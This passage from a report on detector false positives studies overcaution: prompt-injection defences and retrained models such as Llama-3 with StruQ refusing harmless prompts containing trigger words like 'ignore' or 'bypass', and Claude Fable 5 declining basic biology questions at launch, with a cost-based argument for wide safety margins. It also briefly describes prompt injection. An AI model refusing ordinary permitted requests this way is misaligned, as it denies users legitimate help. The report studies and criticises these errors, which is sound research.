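which is the probability that an AI would produce the text, divided by the probability that a person would. A perplexity detector uses only a stand-in for the top of the fraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model would produce a certain formal sentence once in a million attempts, and that people would also produce it once in a million. The ratio is 1, so the sentence is no evidence either way. A slangy sentence might come from the model once in a billion attempts and from people once in a hundred million. Its ratio is 1/10, which points to a person. A detector that uses only the top number sees that the formal sentence is a thousand times more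 probable than the slangy one, and flags it.

Some detectors restore part of the missing information. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words in a text are more probable than alternatives a model could have produced in their place, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. Smirnov measured how often a formal human text received a more machine-like score than an informal one, where 50% would mean no bias either way. The figure was 91% for log-rank, which averages how far down a model's list of guesses each word stands, but 45% for Binoculars and 33% for Fast-DetectGPT. Predictable human prose is therefore a problem for only some of the methods that use probabilities.

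### The Constitution and other much-copied texts

A text can also be predictable because it appeared many times in the language model's training data. Copies of the US Constitution are all over the web, and training adjusts a model to predict each next word in that data. After "in Order to form a more perfect", such a model will give nearly all its probability to "Union". If every word of a passage had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1/0.9, or about 1.1, far below that of ordinary prose by people or machines. A predictability detector would flag the passage, even though no modern chatbot writes in that style unless asked.

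Several detectors apparently flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated, according to *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), which treats it as an extreme example of low perplexity. That explanation makes the claim plausible, but the paper relies on news reports from July 2023, and the claim concerns detectors in use at the time.

The evidence about old books in general is better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,000 excerpts from pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Each detector flagged fewer than one excerpt in 200. This suggests that being old and freely available isn't enough to make commercial detectors flag a book. But few novels appear on the web as often as the Constitution, so the result doesn't rule out errors on the most-quoted texts.

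### The same manuscripts before and after editing

When a study compares learners with native speakers, or journalists with bloggers, the groups may differ in more than their wording. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided much of this problem by comparing two versions of the same text. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers from Wordvice, an English editing service, each in its original form and as corrected by a native-speaking editor. Both versions have the same author, subject and argument, so any difference in a detector's score should come from the wording. One of the paper's three authors works for Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors score edited text.

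Company rules let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical slips such as missing punctuation, but forbid AI rewriting. To measure false-positive rates, Park and colleagues used the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when AI could have played almost no part. They ran 13 freely available detectors on both versions. The table shows the percentage that each of seven detectors flagged.

| Detector | Method | Original | Edited |
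|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | word probabilities | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | probabilities against alternatives | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | local changes in probability | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | two models compared | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The 100% rate for log-rank reflects the threshold more than the writers. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5. Their formula for log-rank places 0.5 at an average logarithm of 5.5. If these are natural logarithms, a text passes as human only when its typical word ranks about 245th or lower on the model's list of guesses, since $e^{5.5} \approx 245$. The manuscripts had an average score of 0.98, which corresponds to a typical rank of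 fourth or fifth. Almost any readable English would fail this test, whoever wrote it. Park and colleagues warn that the absolute rates depend on the thresholds. The threshold is a weaker explanation for the RoBERTa and RADAR figures, because both detectors already output probabilities between 0 and 1.

The same edits raised the rate for Fast-DetectGPT by 6.4 percentage points and lowered it for MAGE by 9.1. The full results in the paper's appendix give slightly different rates for the same years, with a rise of 5.4 points and a fall of 13.0. Heavier editing also tended to mean a larger change. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of manuscripts and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth.

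Park and colleagues suggest that editors make prose more predictable, which would explain why most of the probability-based scores went up. MAGE was trained on labelled examples and evidently learned to treat some feature of unedited second-language prose as a sign of AI, but the researchers could not identify which. The amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in how scores changed, so most of what moves an individual manuscript's score remains unknown. An author who pays for editing therefore becomes less likely to set off one detector and more likely to set off another, and cannot know which one a journal will use.

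Fast-DetectGPT did well in Smirnov's comparison but flagged a quarter of these manuscripts. These results are compatible because Smirnov measured whether formal human texts score higher than informal ones, and a detector can pass that test even if its threshold is so low that it wrongly flags texts of both kinds. Binoculars' false-positive rate of zero is also hard to interpret, because Park and colleagues included no AI-written texts, and a detector with a threshold too high to flag anything would have the same rate.

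### Learners of English and autistic writers

A much larger study of school essays found less bias against English learners than Liang and colleagues did. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detection systems on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of whom were learning English. The learners' essays had the higher average score on 12 of the systems, but the gap was larger than 0.05 on only three: Ghostbuster, Zippy and one version of DeTeCtive.

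On these essays, the three systems with the largest gaps were poor at detecting AI. In a separate test, Stowe and colleagues checked how often each system gave an AI essay a higher score than a human one. Guessing would give 50%. Ghostbuster did so 67% of the time, this version of DeTeCtive 48%, and Zippy 26%. Desklib, the best of the 16, did so over 99% of the time, and its gap between learners and other pupils was 0.001.

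Other differences followed no simple pattern. Most systems flagged pupils from poorer families less often than the rest, and non-White learners more often than White learners. Stowe and colleagues also ran an analysis that held perplexity and essay length constant. This adjustment could hide part of the problem, since low perplexity is one reason a detector might flag a learner, but the gaps in the average scores don't depend on it.

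Autistic writers have also reported false accusations, which some blame on a formulaic style. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the others from general forums with similar personal stories. The detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output, flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because it flagged shorter posts more often, they then cut about 33,000 longer posts to exactly 300 words, and the rates became 1.7% and 1.2%.

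The second gap is large in relative terms, with the odds of a flag about 50% higher for the autism forums, but it amounts to about five extra flags per thousand posts. Predictability doesn't seem to be the cause, since perplexity was nearly the same in both groups and, if anything, slightly higher in the autism forums. The result also calls for caution because posting in a forum is only a rough sign of who is autistic, some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, and the detector is seven years old. The study gives some support to the complaints, but it can't show how a current product would treat an autistic student's essay.

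It also shows that a false-positive rate measured in one study may not hold in another. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2% of these Reddit posts, but the same detector, listed as RoBERTa in the table above, flagged 93% of the manuscripts. Some of the gap may come from the difference between forum posts and academic prose, and the rest from how each team set up the detector.

### Kazakh and Russian

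The risk is greater when people use a detector on a language it wasn't built for. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) tested five free detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 81.4%. Desklib, which had done well on American school essays, flagged 59.3% of the Kazakh passages and 79.6% of the student reports and essays among them. The detector with the 0% rate didn't flag any of the AI-written passages either.

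Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a sample of 52 human passages and found only 33 acceptable. Others broke off in the middle or read like translations. Poor passages cannot explain most of the errors, though, because the detector with the 81.4% rate also flagged 28 of the 33 acceptable ones.

Training a detector on Kazakh helped, but made it prone to flagging short human passages. One such detector flagged 7.6% of the human passages at full length and 24.4% of those that Ozaman cut to their first 50 words. This was partly because 18.5% of the AI passages in the training data had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. The classifier had apparently learned to associate short length with AI text. Pudasaini and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own detectors for English, where the features that best separated human from AI text within one collection were also the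 most sensitive to text length, formatting and changes of subject. In Ozaman's tests, raising the threshold cut the false-positive rate on short passages to 1.0%, but the detector then missed more than half of the text from one of the Kazakh-built language models.

Kazakh is a hard case because four of the main commercial detectors, Turnitin, GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram, don't list it among their supported languages. But false positives are not inevitable for every language other than English, or for every group of learners. Ozaman mentions a Czech replication of the work on non-native writers that found no systematic bias.

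In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) tested whether scores for Russian texts change when the author stays the same but the assignment changes. AI models wrote the texts in the main comparison, so the results are not a count of false positives. Each model wrote on the same task twice, under differently worded instructions, and four methods scored the texts. On average, the change of wording lowered the score on three of the methods and raised it on the fourth.

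Removing the emphasis formatting from a text, without changing its words, also changed the verdict from a confident "machine" to "human", because the software then separated headings from prose differently. A person who writes to a strict template, with set headings and bold type, might be flagged for the same reason, though Kirichenko's experiment doesn't test this directly.

### Commercial detectors on old human text

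Nearly all the high false-positive rates since 2023 come from free detectors that anyone can download. Commercial products have done far better in independent tests. Jabarian and Imas ran 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including their excerpts from novels, through three commercial detectors and a free one. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. The free detector, a version of RoBERTa trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 95%. The ranking changed little at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9.

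They also broke the results down by genre, this time choosing the threshold for each detector and genre that best balanced false positives against misses on these same texts.

| Genre | Average length (words) | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
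| News | 460 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Novels | 967 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The reviews have the highest rates. If these products shared the weakness that Smirnov describes, news and résumés should rank highest, because both are formal and full of stock phrases. The reviews are chatty but short, which gives a detector less text to analyze, so length seems to matter more here than formality.

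A newer test had similar results. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, ran detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known writers, all from before 2022 and divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, with 16 from fiction, two from blogs and one from scientific writing.

These zeros mean more than the one in the Kazakh study, because the same detectors also caught nearly all the AI text that Epoch AI generated with simple prompts. Pangram missed none of 297 such passages and GPTZero missed two. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero still relies on perplexity, together with "burstiness", which measures how much predictability varies across a text, yet it made no errors on 165 passages of scientific prose. A detector can therefore use a marker found in many people's writing and still flag very few of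 those people, if its developers combine the marker with other information and set the threshold well.

Originality.ai's false-positive rate on one kind of fiction may not hold for another. The detector flagged about 10% of Epoch AI's samples from published writers of short fiction, but only 0.3% of Jabarian and Imas's excerpts from novels published before 2000. The two teams also used different versions of the product, and Jabarian and Imas had fitted its threshold to the texts they were testing.

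These results show that AI-text detectors need not have high false-positive rates, and that a figure from a free detector, or from 2023, can't be assumed to hold for a commercial product of 2026. But neither team reported separate results for second-language writers, and the writers Epoch AI sampled were accomplished professionals, so the findings provide little evidence about the kind of student whose essays Liang and colleagues tested. A detector that made no errors on a few hundred passages could also still have a small error rate.

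The results also do not necessarily conflict with Smirnov's. Smirnov argues that the better a detector catches text from AI models it has never seen, the more formal human writing it must wrongly flag. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar models, the ELECTRA detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections. To catch 90% of the familiar kind of AI text, it had to flag only 5.5% of the formal student essays. A company that retrains its detector whenever a new chatbot appears will mostly be dealing with familiar AI text, while a free detector from 2019 or 2023 will be used on text from newer models it has never seen.

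### Retraining on wrongly flagged text

Pangram attributes its low false-positive rate to hard-negative mining. A negative is an example that lacks the thing sought, in this case a text by a person, and a hard negative is one that the detector gets wrong. The developers train the detector and run it on a large collection of human text. Everything it flags must be an error, so they add those texts to the training data with the label "human" and train again. They then repeat the process with more human text.

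Suppose the collection holds a million human texts and the first version of the detector flags 1% of them. Mining yields 10,000 texts that the detector gets wrong. A random sample of 10,000 human texts would have included only about 100 such errors, and the other 9,900 texts would have been of little use for training. If most of the errors are formal essays, the next round of training penalises reliance on predictable wording alone, and the detector's weights shift towards other features that distinguish those essays from AI text. This is similar to a chemist looking for a second property to tell saliva from faeces.

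The method can correct only errors that appear in the collection. If the collection contains no essays by Kazakh teenagers, the detector may keep flagging them without the developers finding out. The texts must also be known to be written by humans, which favours writing from before ChatGPT, even though people's writing habits change. A detector that has learned to accept very formal essays could also miss some that a chatbot wrote.

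Pangram itself claims that mining is responsible. The results from Epoch AI and from Jabarian and Imas are consistent with that claim, but neither team compared the detector with and without mining.

### Human drafts that AI has polished

The rates above are false positive rates only because no AI wrote the texts. Much current writing is harder to classify. As Jabarian and Imas point out, a language model might have generated a whole text, rephrased a non-native speaker's draft, or only corrected the grammar, and an institution may want to treat these cases differently.

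Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, improve the prose of 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%.

*Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes an experiment with letters to a dermatology journal by authors in the United States and three Asian countries. After AI polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the authors' language background. Before polishing, detectors had classed 97% to 100% of them as human, according to *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025). Du and Koga also object that working at an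 American institution is a poor sign of being a native speaker, which weakens the comparison between the two groups but not the finding about polishing.

Most of these flags are correct if a teacher wants to know whether an AI chose the wording, but they are misleading if the question is whether the student did the thinking, since the ideas and findings came from the human draft. Karr and colleagues call the polishing a stand-in for the kind of help that many guidelines allow, but they asked the model to do more than fix grammar. It had to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes. The 64% is therefore not the rate to expect for a student who only runs a spelling and grammar check.

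*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* warns that once a person has edited an AI draft, the boundary between human and AI writing blurs and reliable identification becomes extremely difficult. A single score cannot show whether a mixed text began as an AI draft that a person edited or as a human draft edited with AI.

Recent writing is even harder to classify when we don't know how it was written. Karr and colleagues also tested 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as published. Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. The rates varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2% of the chemistry abstracts and 27% of the theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues rightly decline to call these false positives, because some of the authors may have used AI.

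The study links higher scores to long words and academic vocabulary, but neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in its older sample. This is evidence that the detectors are not simply reacting to the way theologians write, and that the field's prose changed within a decade. The most likely explanation is that some theologians had help from AI. Others may have picked up the style of chatbots from reading so much of it, and a flag on one of their abstracts would be a false positive.

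## Harmless requests that misuse detectors flag

AI-text detectors tend to wrongly flag people who share a way of writing. Misuse detectors respond mainly to a request's topic, so they wrongly flag different people, such as programmers, nurses, crime writers and biology students. A nurse and a poisoner could type exactly the same question about a lethal dose, and a detector given only the question cannot tell them apart.

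### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a phrase and mentioning it. A man who texts "I will kill you" to his neighbour uses a threat, while the neighbour who asks a chatbot, "He texted me 'I will kill you', should I go to the police?" only mentions it. A keyword list gives both messages a point for "kill" because it matches each word separately, regardless of who is speaking to whom. It is likely to flag people who report, translate or study abuse too, since they have to repeat it.

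In July 2018, the Liberty County Vindicator, a Texas newspaper, was posting the US Declaration of Independence on Facebook in daily instalments, and Facebook removed one of them as hate speech. It included the phrase "merciless Indian Savages", which the newspaper suspected was the reason. Facebook restored the post and apologised. The phrase is abusive, but the newspaper was reprinting a historical document.

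### Trigger words in trained detectors

A trained classifier processes the whole sentence, so with the right training examples it could learn to tell a threat from a report of one. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) tested detectors for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text to make an AI system disobey its developer. These attacks often contain words like "ignore" and "override", but so do ordinary questions about computers.

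To find the trigger words, Li and Liu ranked words by how common they were in a collection of attacks, did the same for a collection of ordinary requests, and took the difference:

$$\Delta r(w) = R_{\text{ordinary}}(w) - R_{\text{attack}}(w)$$

Words are ranked by frequency, with the most common word at rank 1. If "override" ranked 4,000th in ordinary requests and 100th in attacks (invented numbers), the difference of 3,900 would make it a strong candidate for a trigger word. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with attacks, leaving 113. The language model wrote harmless sentences around these words: 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. After a manual check, these 339 prompts became a test set called NotInject.

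In 2024, Li and Liu tested four freely available detectors on harmless prompts, and each detector wrongly flagged more than 40% of them. ProtectAIv2, for example, flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" Li and Liu plotted its attention weights, which roughly indicate how much each word influences the result, and found an extremely high weight on "ignore".

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (September 2026) ran eight detectors on the same prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector flagged.

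| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.88% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.77% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.65% |
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
| Granite | 1.77% | 5.31% | 10.62% |

Each column covers 113 prompts, so 0.88% is one prompt. Most of the differences between detectors are too small to mean much, but the number of prompts Granite flagged rose from two to six and then to twelve, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

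These rates are far lower than those of 2024, but that is weak evidence of progress. The four detectors with high rates in 2024 look for prompt injection, while the eight in the table look mainly for harmful content, such as violence or hate speech. The word "ignore" has little to do with violence, so it is unlikely to trigger a detector of harmful content. Llama Guard 3 did well on these prompts in both studies.

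Harmless prompts with words like "kill" are a fairer test of these detectors. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The smaller of two Granite models flagged 72% of them and the larger 27%. WildGuard flagged 23%, the largest Qwen3Guard 20% and Llama Guard 3 about 5%. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had produced almost no false positives on NotInject, so the measured rate depends on which harmless samples the testers choose, as it does with blood tests.

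ShieldGemma's largest version flagged only 2% of PHTest, but it probably also misses a lot of harmful text. Its F1 score, which drops when a detector misses harmful items or flags harmless ones, averaged 36 out of 100 on collections that mix harmful and harmless text. Because this version flags so few harmless prompts, misses are the likelier reason for its low score. LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built themselves, averaged 85.

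According to Lek and colleagues, detectors rely on trigger words because developers usually train them only to produce the right verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". If one phrase is enough to get most training examples right, the detector doesn't have to learn to take the rest of the sentence into account. When the researchers revealed prompts to standard detectors a tenth at a time, the scores often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a phrase like "credit card details" appeared.

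LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the whole text $x$ would be as a harmful request and as a harmless one, and subtracts the logarithms:

$$s(x) = \ln p(x \mid \text{harmful}) - \ln p(x \mid \text{harmless})$$

LLaDA-Guard flags the text if $s$ is above zero. $s$ is the logarithm of the kind of ratio that Smirnov uses to describe an ideal AI-text detector, with harm in place of machine authorship. The word "kill" raises $s$, but "mosquito" can lower it again, because every word affects both probabilities in the ratio. When the same model classified text directly, without this comparison, its average F1 on five collections was 79 instead of 86, so the comparison seems to help. Even so, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of the PHTest prompts.

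### Adding and removing single words

Sentences written around trigger words may be unusual in other ways, so NotInject alone can't prove that the words cause the false positives. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They made two copies of a harmless prompt. They added a trigger word such as "override" or "sudo" (a command that runs a program with administrator rights) to one copy, and a neutral technical term of similar length and the same part of speech to the other. If the trigger word itself causes the refusals, only the first copy should be refused more often than the original.

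Li and colleagues report that a single trigger word raised the refusal rate by 40 to 50 percentage points, while the neutral terms had no such effect. An increase is plausible, but its size looks overstated. The table they cite compares 113 NotInject prompts, each with three trigger words, with about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts from other collections. The increases of 40 and 49 points are for two of the five detectors tested, ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard.

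They also removed the trigger words from the 113 prompts and ran the detectors again. This comparison is fairer because the rest of each prompt stays the same. The next table shows the percentage of harmless prompts flagged in each of the three conditions.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | NotInject without trigger words | NotInject with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 23.8% | 53.9% |
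| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 47.7% | 58.5% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 1.7% | 11.5% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 78.7% | 86.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 86.7% | 87.6% |

For ProtectAIv2, the three trigger words account for 30 of the 40 points. For LakeraGuard, they account for only 11 of the 49, so most of its extra false positives come from something else in these sentences. Part of the explanation may be that deleting a word can leave an odd sentence. FMOPS and Deepset flag most harmless prompts of any kind, so trigger words can add few false positives. Trigger words cause false positives, but the increase from these three ranges from one percentage point to 30, depending on the detector.

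LakeraGuard had done well on NotInject in Li and Liu's tests. It is a commercial product, so the two teams may have tested different versions.

The position of a harmless request in a prompt can also affect whether a model refuses it. Li and colleagues tested language models retrained with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods for resisting prompt injection. They put two harmless exam questions from the same collection into one prompt. On general-knowledge questions, Llama-3 retrained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original Llama-3 refused 4% of the second questions. Attacks in the training data usually came at the end of a prompt, and the model had apparently learned to reject whatever came last. The error is understandable because a second question resembles a planted instruction, but people often ask two things at once.

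### The same words in different subjects

Li and Liu tried to stop their own detector from flagging harmless text that contains trigger words. They ran it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it classed as attacks, although no single token can be an attack. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of those tokens and added the texts to the training data, a method similar to Pangram's hard-negative mining. The resulting detector, InjecGuard, classified 87% of the NotInject prompts correctly.

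The improvement did not carry over to other harmless prompts. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) put trigger words from NotInject into harmless questions for six kinds of AI assistant. InjecGuard flagged 0.9% of the questions about Python programming, but at least 98% of those about shares, films, travel, Covid and shopping. Li and Liu's extra training texts probably resembled NotInject too closely, since the same language model had written both in much the same way.

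Other detectors had high false positive rates on different subjects. ProtectAIv2 flagged 27% of the Python questions and 82% of the travel questions. Deepset flagged every Python question but only 17% of the travel questions. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that Kholkar and Ahuja asked to judge the same questions, flagged between 3% and 13%. GPT-4o had also written the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Some of the wording is stilted (one Python question includes the phrase "Also, once that's obeyed"), so questions written by people might cause fewer false positives.

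Kholkar and Ahuja also trained a detector separately for three of the subjects, using harmless and malicious examples from each. Its false-positive rate on new questions was 2% or less in all three. But it classified 79% of the NotInject prompts correctly, fewer than InjecGuard had.

A trigger word may also cause a refusal only when it appears with certain other words. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested retrained models on 61 harmless technical documents, all containing trigger words. About half concerned ordinary matters, such as how to "override default timeout values". The rest concerned security, such as how to "bypass certificate validation in development environments", a routine step when programmers test software on their own machines. The table shows how many the models refused.

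| Model | Ordinary context | Security context |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 70.0% (21 of 30) | 71.0% (22 of 31) |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.3% (1 of 30) | 45.2% (14 of 31) |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 6.7% (2 of 30) | 64.5% (20 of 31) |

Before retraining, neither Llama-3 nor Mistral refused any of the harmless requests. After retraining with StruQ, a trigger word was often enough to cause a refusal, whatever the context. With SecAlign, a trigger word usually caused a refusal only when it appeared alongside security terms. People who work in computer security would therefore encounter SecAlign's errors far more often than most other users.

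Li and Zhao built the collection as a stress test, looking for harmless prompts that the original models answered and the retrained ones refused, so these percentages don't measure how often the models refuse harmless text in general. They also report that Meta's version of SecAlign wrongly refused only 0.2% of harmless prompts. That figure must come from a larger collection, because one refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%.

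### Closeness in meaning

An embedding detector doesn't depend on particular words, but it still picks up subject and wording much more readily than purpose. A small calculation shows how much purpose would have to count before such a detector could use it. Suppose a harmful request has the vector $(T, P)$, where $T$ stands for its subject and wording and $P$ for its purpose. A doctor's question with the same subject, similar wording and the opposite purpose has the vector $(T, -P)$. Their similarity is

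$$\text{sim} = \frac{T^2 - P^2}{T^2 + P^2}$$

If $P$ is a tenth of $T$, the similarity is 0.98. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector doesn't flag the doctor's question only if $P$ is more than a third of $T$. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single number represents purpose. But a writer's purpose often leaves little trace in the text, so its share of the embedding is likely to be small.

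Harmless professional writing can closely resemble harmful requests. A toxicologist's question names the poison, the dose and the symptoms. A news report of an attack describes what the attackers used and how. A safety manual lists the household chemicals that people must never mix, which is also what someone who wanted to produce a toxic gas would ask for. Each text shares its subject and much of its vocabulary with a harmful request, and it may not state its harmless purpose.

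A classifier trained on embeddings can do better than a similarity threshold. If its training data include many doctors' questions labeled "harmless", it can learn to rely less on subject and more on any traces of purpose in the embedding. But if the harmful examples are about toxicology and the harmless ones are about recipes and train times, the classifier can separate them by subject alone, and it will flag toxicologists' harmless questions.

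Other detectors read activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a request. These may contain more information about purpose than an embedding does, because giving a useful answer requires the model to infer what the user wants. Latent Guard reads activations, yet it flagged the essay writer's request because of the word "murder". The model itself answered the request, so its activations probably contained the information needed to let it through. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* describes this error, and its title states the paper's general conclusion.

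In one experiment, Lek and colleagues measured a related problem in detectors built on language models, rather than in embedding or activation detectors. They paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe question and then with an unsafe one. The detectors had to judge only the answer, so changing the question should have made no difference. But when the question was unsafe, the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rise was almost zero for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use different instructions for judging questions and answers. The other detectors may flag a chatbot's sensible reply because the question was alarming.

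### Claude Fable 5 and biology

For two months in 2026, one of the most widely discussed misuse detectors treated almost any biology request as a marker of misuse. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic has since explained that it intentionally blocked almost all biology requests at launch because its own assessments had found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

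*Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test by The Verge. Fable 5 would not describe a cell membrane or explain mitochondria, the causes of hay fever, how asthma drugs work or how antibiotic resistance develops. It sometimes answered "What is DNA?" and "What is cancer?" Opus 4.8 fully answered nearly all the questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 was more forthcoming about chemistry, and briefly described the explosive TNT without saying how to make it.

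Researchers had more serious complaints. Silicon Canals reports that a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's global health division, saw the classifier fire on practically the first turn of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page, says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a fallback. An epidemic modeler's project files might therefore be enough to trigger the classifier.

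According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. (Silicon Canals misquotes this as "more than 95% of sessions", apparently confusing it with the share of sessions that had no fallback, which Fortune (2026) gives as at least 95%.) The average could be this low even if the safeguards blocked almost all biology. Suppose 2% of sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, along with 1% of the rest. The overall rate is then $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.01$, or about 3%. A biology teacher would see a fallback in every session about biology, even though most users would rarely see one.

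In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had revised the rules with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and the new rules described harmless uses in detail. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

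The 85% is a reduction in all biology fallbacks, including correct ones, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If people asked the same questions before and after the change, at least 85% of the requests that used to fall back are ones Anthropic now considers acceptable, or at any rate no longer stops. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 15% are harmless. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate for such requests.

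By September, the same help page listed biology among the categories with Anthropic's lowest false-positive rates. These rates come from the company's own count, which leaves out flags on legitimate dual-use research. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. The report doesn't make clear whether the 85% is the August reduction or a further one.

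### Deliberate and mistaken false positives

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin causes the classifier to flag any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, and that this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The same announcement introduced a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

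A false positive inside the safety margin is deliberate. When the June classifier stopped a pupil from asking Fable 5 about mitochondria, it was working as Anthropic intended. If the August classifier stops the same question, that is a mistake, because the new rules allow it, though the pupil sees the same message. More training examples can correct a mistake, but a deliberate false positive will continue, however good the classifier becomes, until the company moves the boundary. A laboratory sets a similar boundary when it chooses to watch a saliva test for 40 minutes instead of 10. In August, Anthropic both moved the boundary and improved the classifier, so we can't tell how much of the 85% is due to each change.

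The distinction also matters when people compare detectors. An outside tester who measures a high false-positive rate can't tell from the rate alone whether the developer built a poor classifier or drew a cautious boundary. If the developer published its rules in enough detail, the tester could separate the two kinds of error.

The argument for a wide margin rests on unequal costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is part of an attempt to cause serious harm, $C_m$ the cost of missing such an attempt, and $C_f$ the cost of blocking a harmless request. Blocking is the better choice, on average, when the expected cost of letting the request through is higher than the expected cost of blocking it:

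$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a miss is a million times as bad as a false positive, the developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Anthropic makes the same argument without numbers when it says that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Fallback also lowers $C_f$, the harm from a false positive, because the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. The margin also means that if the classifier wrongly lets through a request near the boundary, that request is probably harmless.

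Anthropic also had a practical reason to close off biology, because it did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate everyday biology from dangerous biology. Waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, while closing off biology let programmers and office workers use Fable 5 in the meantime. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes the company as being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expecting fallbacks on harmless requests to decline, which they did for biology.

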